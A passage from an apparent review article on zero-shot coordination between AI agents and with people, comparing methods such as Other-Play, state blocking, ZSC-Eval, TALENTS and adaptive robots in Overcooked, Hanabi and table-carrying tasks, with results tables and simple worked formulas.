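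At $\alpha = 8.3$, the formula above implies that a Bob who has seen the pet names it correctly about 70% of the time, names it wrongly 6% of the time, and otherwise declines to guess. This earns 6.6 on average before the penalty. With a penalty of 3, Alice can expect 3.6 from showing Bob the pet, so she prefers this to ending the game. With a penalty of 8, she can expect −1.4, so she ends the game, although showing the pet would still earn 2 if both players took their best actions. In the experiments, agents trained with low entropy formed incompatible codes in this version, and agents trained with high entropy settled for a reward of 1.

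High entropy can also make agents miss an option that strangers could easily agree on. In another of Forkel and colleagues' games, two players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. They earn 2 if both choose action 3, and nothing if their choices differ. With enough randomness, actions 1 and 2 look equally good and action 3 looks worse. The final policies therefore choose randomly between actions 1 and 2 and average 1.5, although always choosing action 3 would earn 2.

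The same thing seems to happen on a larger scale in Yokai, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn to play effectively. Forkel and colleagues think other settings might do better, but their results suggest that agents don't coordinate usefully once the bonus is that large.

Also in Yokai, Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents score about as well with partners from other versions of the code (4.85, 95% confidence interval 4.75 to 4.94) as with partners from their own version (4.89, 4.61 to 5.17). The intervals are wide enough that a difference of a few tenths of a point is still possible. They had discarded 11 of their 22 versions because those averaged below 5 in self-play.

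The result supports using cross-play between runs of the same code to test Other-Play, but only in one game and among versions that learned to play well. The 2020 results from Hanabi are less reassuring because Other-Play agents with more complicated networks developed different strategies, although those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly.

### Kitchens with hidden recipes

Robust training looks worse in OvercookedV2 than in Hanabi. Gessler and colleagues built three pairs of kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. The first pair has a button that reveals the recipe but incurs a penalty. The second pair has no button, but the cooks find out after each delivery whether the dish was right. The third pair has no button or feedback, so the cook who sees the recipe can only show it by putting the correct ingredients in a pot. A wrong dish loses 20 points.

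For Other-Play, Gessler and colleagues made the recipe ingredients interchangeable, as the colours are in Hanabi. The last column gives the best cross-play score among the four methods they tried.

| Kitchen | Best self-play score | Other-Play, own copy | Self-play loss | Other-Play, separate runs | Best with separate runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button, simple | 156 | 122 | 34 | 4 | 46 |
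| Button, ring | 165 | 121 | 44 | −9 | 6 |
| Feedback, simple | 161 | 121 | 40 | −3 | 6 |
| Feedback, wide | 194 | 175 | 19 | −11 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 149 | 23 | 47 | 112 |
| Demonstration, wide | 192 | 162 | 30 | 62 | 62 |

Agents trained with Other-Play scored 10% to 27% below the best self-play score, compared with less than 1% below in Hanabi. Their cross-play scores also improved much less than in Hanabi, and were close to zero in four of the six kitchens. Self-play agents signal the recipe with arbitrary acts, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. Other-Play discourages some of these signals, but the agents evidently didn't learn a reliable alternative.

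In the simple demonstration kitchen, agents that practised with copies of themselves from varied starting positions scored 112 points, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 36. So unfamiliar situations caused much of the failure, even in a kitchen with hidden information. But in the button and feedback kitchens, cross-play scores stayed below zero even with varied starts.

Other-Play requires designers to know in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) has agents learn this instead. Each designer trains several self-play agents, then searches for ways to relabel their observations and actions without lowering their scores. These relabellings don't have to preserve the rules of the game, so they can convert one strategy into another that differs in more than the names of colours.

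In two-player Hanabi, training with the learned relabellings reduced the self-play score from 24.04 to 23.74 and raised cross-play from 4.02 to 21.64. In the simple button kitchen, the same approach reduced self-play from 162 to 28 and raised cross-play from 6.7 to 15.8. The agents lost 134 points with copies of themselves and gained about 9 with strangers. Much of that loss is probably avoidable, because the Fictitious Co-Play agents of Gessler and colleagues scored 64 in self-play and 46 in cross-play in the same kitchen. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but robust training clearly fell well short of what is possible.

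### Practising with partners that take other routes

When nothing is hidden, private conventions are mostly about who goes where. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, prepare agents for this by training partners that have to avoid particular situations. The partner's reward is

$$\tilde{R} = R - c\sum_{\tilde{s}}\frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s}\rVert + \epsilon}$$

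Here $R$ is the normal reward, $s'$ is the situation that the team has reached, and each $\tilde{s}$ is a blocked situation. The penalty grows as the team approaches a blocked situation. The constant $c$ scales the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, if the usual route round a kitchen is blocked, the partner learns another. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate. The main agent receives only the normal reward, and practises partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners.

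In one test, four agents started in the middle of a grid and spread out to four destinations, which they could divide in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236, and state blocking scored 982 and 957. Compared with ordinary self-play, state blocking lost less than 1% of the reward with copies and removed almost all of the loss with agents from other runs.

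The results in four of the original Overcooked kitchens are similar. In each cell, the first number is the agent's score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score across runs.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
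| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking lost no self-play reward in three of the kitchens, where it had the highest self-play score of all seven methods in the study, and it lost 7 points in the fourth. Fictitious Co-Play lost between 33 and 174 points in the same kitchens, so its losses are a poor guide to how much reward agents must give up to be robust. One difference is that agents trained with state blocking also practise with copies of themselves. When Kang and colleagues removed this practice in Counter Circuit, even the score between agents from different training runs fell from 168 to 69.

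The improvement over ordinary self-play may be smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings for each environment, and their self-play agents seem to have been rather weak. Those agents averaged 187 across runs in Cramped Room, while the self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues averaged 257. In a study with 40 human participants, state blocking also had the highest scores in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

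### What makes a convention valuable

Conventions can add a lot of reward when one player knows something that its partner needs and cannot see. No player has such information in the original kitchens, and agents there can become robust with little or no loss in self-play score. As in the pet-guessing game, though, a convention adds only the reward that players would lose by sharing the information openly. If pressing the recipe button carried no penalty, a private signal would only save the cook a walk to the button. Literal hints in Hanabi have no direct penalty, but they use up tokens, which is why a team without conventions scores about 3 points less.

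A convention can be valuable without being private if the rules of the game favour it over the alternatives. In Hanabi, numbers have an order but colours do not, so number hints are a natural way to show that a card is playable, and separate training runs can find the same convention. In the pet-guessing game, the rules don't favour any particular meaning for the light, so everything the light adds to the score depends on a private agreement.

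Private conventions fail more badly with strangers when there are more players. In Forkel and colleagues' results, low-entropy agents paired with partners from other training runs averaged 15.45 points with two players, 3.57 with three and about 0.3 with four or five. A larger team has more members who can misread a signal, and three mistakes end the game with no points. Yet high entropy lowered self-play scores by less than 1 point at every team size, so private conventions did not become much more useful among copies as teams grew.

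Conventions matter less if agents can see a clash coming and avoid it. In the game with four destinations, an agent that sees another heading for its square can choose a different square. But a cook who receives the wrong signal about a hidden recipe may not discover the mistake until the team has delivered the dish and lost 20 points.

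## How well do agents recognise a partner and respond to it?

Even a cook who notices a misunderstanding at once has to know what to do instead. Memory removes the loss with a known partner only if the agent works out how the partner plays and also has a good response ready. Suppose that an agent $r$ chooses among a set $L$ of responses. Its best-response gap with partner $p$ then has two parts:

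$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi} J(\pi,p) - \max_{\ell\in L} J(\ell,p)}_{\text{missing response}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\ell\in L} J(\ell,p) - J(r,p)}_{\text{poor recognition}}$$

If the best possible response earns 200 points, the best response in the agent's set earns 170 and the agent earns 150, then the agent loses 30 points because the set lacks the ideal response and 20 because it chose badly or late. An agent that switches responses during a round can occasionally beat every response in the set, which would make the recognition term negative. The agent may lose more if one network has to hold every response, because that network may learn each response less well than a separate network would.

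### How far agents fall short of the best response

In *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the method that became ZSC-Eval, the benchmark built around Best Response Proximity. Their test partners come from varied reward functions. For example, picking up an onion may carry a penalty of 20, no reward or a bonus of 10, and delivering a soup may carry a penalty. This gives up to 194 candidates per kitchen. They train an approximate best response for each candidate and discard any candidate that can't deliver a single soup even with that teammate.

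They then choose up to 30 partners that call for different responses. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same teammate. If one fetches onions from the left and the other from the right, the best teammate for both may simply handle the plates. Wang and colleagues therefore describe each best response by a list of numbers $\theta_i$, which counts events such as pot fillings and deliveries, and look for the set of partners with the largest determinant

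$$\det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

For two responses whose lists have length 1 and similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. It is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.1, so near-duplicates add little. Half-trained versions of the chosen partners add a range of skill levels.

The football results give the clearest overall figures. Three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, and the tested agent plays with unfamiliar teammates.

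| Method | Training partners | Best Response Proximity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | 0.20 |
| E3T | Copies that act partly at random | 0.66 |
| COLE | A pool that grows during training | 0.75 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play agents and their earlier versions | 0.78 |
| MEP | Self-play agents with a bonus for variety | 0.78 |
| HSP | Agents with varied reward functions, and MEP agents | 0.80 |
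| TrajeDi | Agents trained to play differently from each other | 0.81 |

The five best methods earned between 75% and 81% of the reward of the best response, a teammate tailor-made for the partner, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The top method scored about 0.40 goals per episode, so the best response would score roughly 0.5. E3T normally learns to predict its partner's actions, but Wang and colleagues left that part out, so its lower score is weak evidence about the value of recognising a partner.

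In Overcooked, how far agents fell short of the best response depended on both the kitchen and the partner. The methods differed little in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play agents did well. They differed more in kitchens where the cooks share equipment, and more still when Wang and colleagues added several recipes or a narrow corridor. HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons across nine kitchens and three population sizes, while self-play came last in 22. HSP may not do as well with other partners, because its training partners come from much the same kind of reward function as the test partners.

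All the methods did worse, relative to the best response, with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training populations also helped less with experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the populations contain too few different kinds of expert. If so, the agents lack suitable responses to experts. An expert is probably not much harder to recognise than a moderately skilled cook, but an agent that has not trained with experts may not have learned to keep up with them.

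The test partners seem to be a reasonable substitute for people. Wang and colleagues collected valid results from 145 participants and compared how five methods ranked with people and with the test partners. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit, where the correlation was only 0.10 with ordinary self-play partners. However, Best Response Proximity gives one number for the whole shortfall, so an agent that fails to recognise its partner can get the same score as one that recognises it but has no good response.

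### Choosing among specialists

One way to separate these causes is to compare a single response trained for all partners with several specialists, each trained for some of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) suspected that training with a whole population often produces a fixed policy that is acceptable with every partner, because learning to adapt is harder.

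The first test was a guessing game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter from A to D. Bob earns 1 for naming the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets nothing if he doesn't guess. He then sees the correct number, so he can gradually learn Alice's code.

If Alice uses a different letter for each number, there are 24 possible codes. An ideal newcomer would decline to guess whenever a new letter appeared, until it had seen three letters and could work out the fourth. It would earn about 13 points, compared with 16 for a teammate who knew the code from the start. Having to recognise a partner's code therefore reduces the reward in this game by at least 19%, however well the agent has trained.

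Ni and colleagues trained Bobs with pools of Alices of different sizes and tested them with new Alices. With small pools, a single Bob trained for the whole pool did about as well as a method that chose among specialised Bobs. As the pool grew, the single Bob did worse than that method. It had more codes to learn, and it learned a policy that adapted less.

In Overcooked, their method works as follows:

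1. Train ten self-play pairs, each with extra random rewards for events such as picking up a plate.
2. Put pairs that cooperate well with each other into the same cluster.
3. Train one best response for each cluster.
4. Train a recurrent network for each cluster to predict the partner's next task, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, and one more network with data from all the clusters.
5. During play, compare each cluster's predictions with those of the general network, and use the specialist whose cluster has matched most closely so far.

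The similarity of two pairs $A$ and $B$ is the reward they earn after swapping partners, as a share of what they earn with their own:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

If both pairs earn 200 with their own partners and 100 after the swap, the similarity is 0.5. The clustering program sets the number of clusters automatically, and it found three in a large kitchen designed for the study. The agent starts each round with a randomly chosen specialist because it has not yet seen its partner act.

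The researchers tested the agent with ten new partners in each of seven kitchens. It matched or beat the single best response in six kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. Scores were lower overall with limited sight. Gessler and colleagues found that agents can do well under that restriction with partners they trained with, in partially observable versions of all the original kitchens. Part of the drop may therefore come from having fewer clues about an unfamiliar partner.

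Further tests by Ni and colleagues show that recognition matters. Average reward fell when they kept the clusters but removed the program that chooses a specialist. It also fell when the agent reconsidered its choice less often, when it could use only the partner's most recent actions, and when they removed the clustering. Varying the number of clusters from two to five made little difference, with average scaled rewards of about 0.7 to 0.8.

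The results also suggest that the agents lacked some of the responses they needed. In Counter Circuit, both the single response and the set of specialists improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 agents, and the specialists improved more. If recognising partners were the only problem, extra training partners would have helped much less.

Ni and colleagues compared their agent with an "oracle", the teammate that had trained with the unfamiliar partner. The oracle has already learned a response to that partner and doesn't need to recognise it, so its lead over their agent combines the reward lost in recognising the partner with the reward lost in responding to it. The oracle may also fall short of the best response, since two agents that train together can settle on a mediocre plan.

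CBPR, a rival method that chooses among specialists by updating its beliefs with Bayes' theorem, picked the same action as the oracle more often than Ni and colleagues' agent did, but had a lower average reward. Some mistakes evidently reduce the reward much more than others. For example, blocking a corridor while the partner carries a soup is worse than choosing the longer of two free routes.

Part of the difference between the specialists and the single response may come from extra training or memory rather than specialisation. Each specialist seems to have had as much training as the single response, 40 million steps, so a set of three had about three times as much in total. The prediction networks were also recurrent and could remember the partner's actions, but Ni and colleagues do not describe any such memory in the single response.

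### One network with a list of strategies

An agent can also keep all its responses in one network and choose among them with a label. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this with TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. They record games between agents in a training population and train a network to compress 50 steps of play into eight numbers, from which it predicts the agent's next 50 actions. They then cluster similar sets of numbers. The same network can generate new training partners from each cluster.

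The main agent practises with these generated partners and receives each partner's cluster label. For each label, it learns adjustments that make some actions more likely and others less likely. Most of what the agent learns therefore applies to all partners, as in the task module of Shih and colleagues.

With an unfamiliar partner the agent has to find the label itself. It gives each of $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$, and after every move it checks what probability $p_c$ each cluster had given to the partner's action. Apart from a cap on large errors, the update is

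$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\,p_c^{0.2}}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k^{0.2}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow 0.6\,\tilde w_c + \frac{0.4}{K}$$

Suppose two clusters have equal weights, and one gave the partner's action a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.4. The first cluster's weight rises to 53%, and the last step lowers it to 52%. The agent uses the label with the largest weight, so even this small lead determines what it does next.

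The last step divides 40% of the weight equally among the clusters, so the agent can never rule one out. With 11 clusters, each keeps at least 3.6% of the weight. This step also makes the agent forget quickly. If later actions favour no cluster, only 8% of one cluster's lead over another remains after five moves.

The best length of memory depends on how stable the partner is. Quick forgetting helps when the partner changes. Li and colleagues replaced the partner with a different one halfway through a round of 2,400 steps. An agent that never redistributed its weights across labels kept the old label, because 1,200 steps of evidence still favoured it, and earned less in the second half. Ni and colleagues found that using more of the history improved performance with partners that did not change.

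Li and colleagues used a harder version of Overcooked with two burrito recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. They tested each agent with 12 new partners that had varied reward functions. They compared their method with two others. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but has no clusters or labels. The other method is a single best response to the original population.

| Training population | Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
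| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious Co-Play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
| | Single response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| MEP | TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| | GAMMA | 682 | 575 | 32 | 369 |
| | Single response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Varied rewards | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| | Single response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

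TALENTS had the highest average in three of the four kitchens with every training population, although the Hallway scores varied widely between runs. The reason the single response scored lower differs between kitchens. In Ring, its score rose from 289 to 640 when its training partners had varied rewards, as the test partners did. That left it only 8 points behind TALENTS, so most of its earlier shortfall came from training with partners unlike the test partners.

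In Open, the same change added only 43 points, and the single response still scored 373 points less than TALENTS. GAMMA closed 104 points of that gap without any labels. The remaining 268 points are the best estimate in these results of the gain from learning separate responses and choosing among them, though GAMMA and TALENTS also choose their training partners differently.

In Forced Coordination, the single response earned more than TALENTS with all three populations. With varied rewards, TALENTS earned 28% less. Li and colleagues explain that the division of labour in this kitchen is obvious, so identifying a partner's strategy gains little. Many generated partners were also weak or uncooperative, and since neither cook can complete an order alone, the agent rarely received a reward to learn from. It cooked less well as a result, and its ability to recognise partners did not make up the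 difference.

Another test varied the number of clusters, apparently in Open. With one cluster, the agent had nothing to choose between and scored 651. With 11, the number the clustering program recommended, it scored 866, or 33% more. The scores in between rose unevenly, with 702 for two clusters, 620 for four and 741 for eight, and the agent did worse with more than 11. The clusters also determine which partners the agent practises with, so this test doesn't isolate the benefit of labels.

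One network can apparently learn to adapt reasonably well without a list of strategies. In a preliminary comparison across the kitchens, the full version of E3T, which predicts its partner's actions, averaged 549 and TALENTS averaged 606. The standard errors are 25 and 28, so the difference could be due to chance. PACE averaged only 313, less than the single response, probably because it learns about a partner over several episodes and had too little time.

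In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS also scored higher than teams with GAMMA or the single response, and the difference was statistically significant. Each participant played one four-minute round with each agent, with the agents slowed to roughly human speed. Participants found teamwork with TALENTS more fluent than with the single response. These results are encouraging because TALENTS had never learned from human games, and people vary more than trained agents do.

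### Recognising a partner without responding

The gap between recognising a partner and responding to it can be more visible in agents built on language models. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues tested such agents in the same burrito game as Li and colleagues. The language model picks a task, such as boiling rice, and an ordinary program carries it out. An agent may notice during a task that its partner has started the same job, but still finish its own.

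Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, added a small program that tracks what the partner is doing. It starts with beliefs based on the tasks the partner has completed and uses Bayes' theorem to update them from the partner's recent moves. The agent doesn't know how its partner carries out each task, so it assumes the partner would move as the agent itself would.

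The program interrupts the agent when the partner's recent moves had a combined probability below 4% under the most likely task, as two moves with a probability of 15% each would. Its estimate of the task must also have been stable and at least 65% certain. After interrupting, the program asks the language model for a new plan.

Goel and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, neither of which is among the newest models. They measured how often the agent identified the partner's current task. They also measured how often it acted unhelpfully despite identifying the task correctly, which they call the belief-action gap.

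| | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct estimate, with interruption | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Correct estimate, comparison agent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| Belief-action gap, with interruption | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| Belief-action gap, comparison agent | 41% | 38% | 47% |

The two agents recognised the partner's task equally well, but in Open the comparison agent responded badly about twice as often. Goel and colleagues label the comparison agent ProAgent, an existing agent that does not revise its beliefs during play, but its figures match those they report elsewhere for their own agent with interruption switched off. If that is what they compared, the test is stronger than a comparison with ProAgent, because the two agents would differ only in when they act on the same estimate.

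These percentages suggest that in Open, the agent without interruption misjudged its partner's task roughly 22% of the time and responded badly to a correct estimate another 32% of the time. Once it learned to interrupt itself, the figures were roughly 21% and 16%, so mistaken estimates became slightly more common than poor responses. This breakdown assumes that the estimates are as accurate when the agent makes a decision as they are at other times. It also relies on a fixed list of which tasks go together, which doesn't change with what the kitchen needs.

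The rewards support the same conclusion. The next table shows results averaged over 12 partners, which Goel and colleagues divided into three groups by the partners' task preferences.

| Use of the estimate | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 790 | 345 | 10 |
| Told to the language model | 854 | 423 | 11 |
| Used to interrupt | 1,012 | 437 | 13 |
| Both | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |

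In Open, telling the language model what the partner was probably doing added 64 points, while using the same information to interrupt the agent added 222. The results varied a lot between runs. Adding interruption clearly helped with two of the three groups of partners in Open, but its benefit was uncertain elsewhere.

Replanning more often did not reliably help. With one group in Open, the agent replanned twice per episode and earned 1,533 points. An agent that replanned whenever its partner finished a task or picked up a relevant item did so 169 times and earned 1,510.

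Even with good timing, the language model's plans limited the score in two of the kitchens. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the language-model agent using GPT-4o averaged 467 in Ring and 14 in Forced Coordination, while TALENTS averaged 1,064 and 42. The language-model agent did better in Open, averaging 1,097 to TALENTS's 904. GPT-5.2 was not consistently better than GPT-4o, but a newer model might plan better. These results also concern the partner's current task, which is easier to observe than the lasting habits that distinguish one partner from another.

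### Where the remaining loss comes from

A slow start can explain only a small part of the loss in long rounds. An agent that earned nothing for its first 50 steps would lose about 2% of its reward in a 2,400-step round and 12.5% in a 400-step one. Shortfalls of 20% or more in long rounds must therefore come mostly from something else, unless the agent keeps misjudging its partner. The language-model agents do seem to keep making such errors, as their estimates were wrong 21% to 40% of the time.

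For agents trained by trial and error, not having learned how to respond to a partner is probably a larger problem than failing to recognise it. The methods in ZSC-Eval did worst with expert partners. More training partners improved both kinds of agent in Counter Circuit, and a better-matched population more than doubled the single response's score in Ring. When the partner is known, designers can avoid much of this loss by including it in training. The shortfall of about 20% in football in ZSC-Eval therefore probably overstates how much a robust agent must lose with a partner it has practised with.

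The evidence that one network cannot hold enough responses is weaker. The single response fell behind in the guessing game as the number of codes grew, and did badly in Open even after training with suitable partners. But neither Ni and colleagues nor Li and colleagues describe a memory component in their single responses, such as the LSTM in the original version of Fictitious Co-Play. TALENTS keeps all its responses in one network, and E3T came close to TALENTS without labels. These results show that ordinary training often fails to produce an adaptive policy, but they don't establish that one network lacks the capacity for one.

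A few studies compare their agent with one that knows its partner. Barrett and Stone's football agent soon scored about as often as one that knew its team from the start, so poor recognition accounted for little of the loss with those seven teams. ZSC-Eval compares its agents with teammates made for each partner, as do Ni and colleagues, but those teammates both know the partner better and respond to it better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition.

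Ni and colleagues did not test their agent with the right specialist chosen for it, Li and colleagues did not give TALENTS the right label during a test, and Goel and colleagues did not tell their language-model agent its partner's true task. Nobody can know in advance which cluster best suits a new partner, but researchers could play a full round with every specialist and keep the highest score. The difference between that score and the agent's own would estimate the loss from poor recognition. The difference between that score and the score of a teammate made for that partner would estimate the loss from missing responses. Comparing one network with a set of separate specialists, given the same labels and the same total training, would show how much the network loses by holding all the responses itself.

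## Who should adapt: the agent, its partner or both?

Comparing an agent with the best response assumes the partner's behaviour is fixed. But a partner may change its plan to suit the agent, so the agent can try to lead instead of following. An agent that follows a weak partner can earn only as much reward as that partner's plan allows. An agent that sticks to a better plan may earn more if the partner adopts it, and less if the partner doesn't.

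In the ten-round matrix game, an agent that opens with the safe action, action 3, and then copies its partner earns 1 point less than the best response to a partner that always plays action 1 or always plays action 2. If the partner uses the same rule, both play action 3 in every round and they earn 10 in total. An agent that played action 1 throughout would earn 1 in the first round and 2 in every later round, as the partner copied it, for a total of 19. The copying agent's best-response gap is therefore 9 points when its partner also copies.

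The best response depends on how a partner reacts to the agent as well as on what it does unprompted. Designers who have a known partner's program can learn its reactions in simulation. With a person or an unfamiliar partner, the agent has to learn them during play.

### An adaptable agent that earned less

Jha and colleagues tested their Overcooked generalists, which were trained in many kitchens, with 80 people recruited online. Half of them played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring, which the researchers considered the hardest of the standard kitchens. Each person played 200-step rounds with several kinds of agent in random order. After each round, they answered seven questions about their partner, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was.

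The generalists earned more than self-play agents and significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play agents, but less than E3T agents. People nevertheless rated the generalists and their fine-tuned copies above all the other agents. They found the generalists the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable partners, and the least frustrating. The generalists also collided with people least often. The fine-tuned copies' ratings were significantly better than E3T's (p < .01). The answers to the seven questions tended to rise and fall together, so they are closer to one overall judgement than to seven separate findings.

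E3T is short for Efficient End-to-End Training. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, designed it to avoid the expense of training a population of partners. The agent practises with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy $\pi_e$ with random actions $\pi_r$, which *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) writes as

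$$\pi_p = \epsilon\,\pi_r + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e$$

Jha and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to about one half, so the agent got plenty of practice in predicting and working with an unreliable partner.

The comparison has a serious confound, because the E3T agents had trained in the kitchen where people played with them and the generalists had never seen it. Knowing the kitchen matters a great deal, since people rated self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen the most frustrating of all. Generalists fine-tuned in the test kitchen still earned less than E3T. This weakens the explanation that E3T did better because it knew the kitchen, but doesn't rule it out, because the fine-tuned generalists had only a thirtieth as much practice there.

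Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people lowers the score when those people have a poor plan. They noticed that the generalists were good at getting out of a person's way, even when this might reduce the reward. People rated E3T as less adaptive, and it may have focused on the score instead.

To test this explanation, researchers would need to give both kinds of agent the same practice in the same kitchen and pair them with scripted partners. In Counter Circuit, one scripted cook could carry onions the long way round, while another passed them across the counter, which is faster. If following causes the loss, the generalist should earn less reward than E3T with the first cook and the same reward with the second. A third cook could start by carrying onions and switch to passing them once its partner began using the counter, which would show whether either agent gains by leading.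 If the generalist earned less than E3T by the same amount with all three cooks, the way it follows its partner would probably not be the cause.

Adaptable agents do not always earn less. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, changes its response during a round. With trained partners, it scored at least as well as E3T.

### Robots that find out whether a person will follow

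Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, designed a robot that decides during a task whether to lead or follow. A person and the robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor can then detect it, but the person may not know this. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

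The robot's model of the person has one unknown, their *adaptability* $\alpha$. This is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan at the next step after a disagreement. The robot considers five values, from 0 (never switches) to 1 (always switches) in steps of 0.25. It starts by turning the table its own way and updates its beliefs with Bayes' theorem. Leaving aside a small allowance for random actions, each refusal changes them by

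$$P(\alpha \mid \text{refusal}) \propto (1-\alpha)\,P(\alpha)$$

If all five values are equally likely at first, the expected chance that the person will switch is 50%. It falls to 25% after one refusal and to 17% after two.

Suppose the better plan earns 20, the person's plan earns 15 and each further attempt to lead reduces the reward by 1. If the person switches with probability $q$, another attempt gains $5q$ on average before that reduction, so it is worth making only if $q$ is above 20%. The robot should therefore try again after the first refusal and give in after the second. The real robot plans over the whole task instead of one attempt at a time, but in simulation it also gave in after two steps with a person who never adapts.

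Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people, who chose which way to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position, to make turning it that way look quicker, and the researchers kept only people who preferred that position. Some people worked with the robot just described and others with a robot that never switched to the person's plan. A third group worked with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them.

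With the robot that could lead or follow, 57% of people ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% for the robot that learned their preference (p = .036). Everyone used the better plan with the fixed robot, because they could not finish otherwise. Under the made-up rewards above, and ignoring any reward lost to disagreements, teams would average 20 with the fixed robot, 17.9 with the robot that could lead or follow, and 16.3 with the robot that learned their preference.

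The fixed robot did best on the task, but people trusted it less than the robot that could give in (p = .048), and 20% of them criticised its behaviour. Satisfaction with the two robots did not differ significantly. Nikolaidis and colleagues warn that people who lose trust in a robot may stop using it, which a short experiment cannot capture.

Giving in can also encourage a partner to hold out next time. A second experiment had two parts, and 43 people carried the table in both. People who got their way in the first part came to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched to its plan in the second. In a third experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where each had to pick a side. Of those who had insisted on their own plan with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, while only half of those who had followed the robot followed it again. One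 person explained that the robot had eventually given way with the table, "so I stood my ground".

Conceding to a known partner may therefore lose more reward than conceding to a stranger, because the known partner remembers the concession. Successful leading could also be more beneficial with a known partner, since everyone who adopted the better plan in the first part of the second experiment kept to it in the next.

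People may also refuse to follow because they don't know what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how a person's expectations of the robot change. The robot chooses between showing the person what it can do and taking the best action given what the person already knows. Teams performed significantly better with this robot than with one that assumed people would adapt to it completely.

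### When both agents adapt

When both partners adapt, they can fail to coordinate. In an early version of the table-carrying robot, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people respond only to the last step. In a pilot study with 30 people, person and robot kept changing plans at the same moment in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who both step aside in the same direction. The researchers dealt with this by assuming that people remember three steps.

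The same thing can happen in the matrix game. Suppose two agents copy each other's last action, but one starts with action 1 and the other with action 2. They swap actions every round, so their actions never match, and they finish ten rounds with −20.

Randomness can break the cycle. Let both agents choose between actions 1 and 2 at random until they match, and then keep to that action. Until then, each round averages 0, because a match and a clash are equally likely. The probability that they have matched before round $t$ is $1 - 1/2^{t-1}$, and every later round earns 2, so the expected total is

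$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 2\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{t-1}}\right) \approx 16$$

A pair with an agreed convention earns 20, and a pair that always plays safe earns 10. The random pair loses about 4 points however long the game lasts, and it earns more than the safe pair in games of four rounds or more.

The safe action makes it possible to do better still. Suppose each agent plays action 3 half the time, and actions 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. If only one of them plays action 1 or 2, that agent becomes the leader and the other follows. If both happen to choose the same one, they keep to it. Otherwise they try again. The expected loss $L$, compared with earning 2 in every round, is

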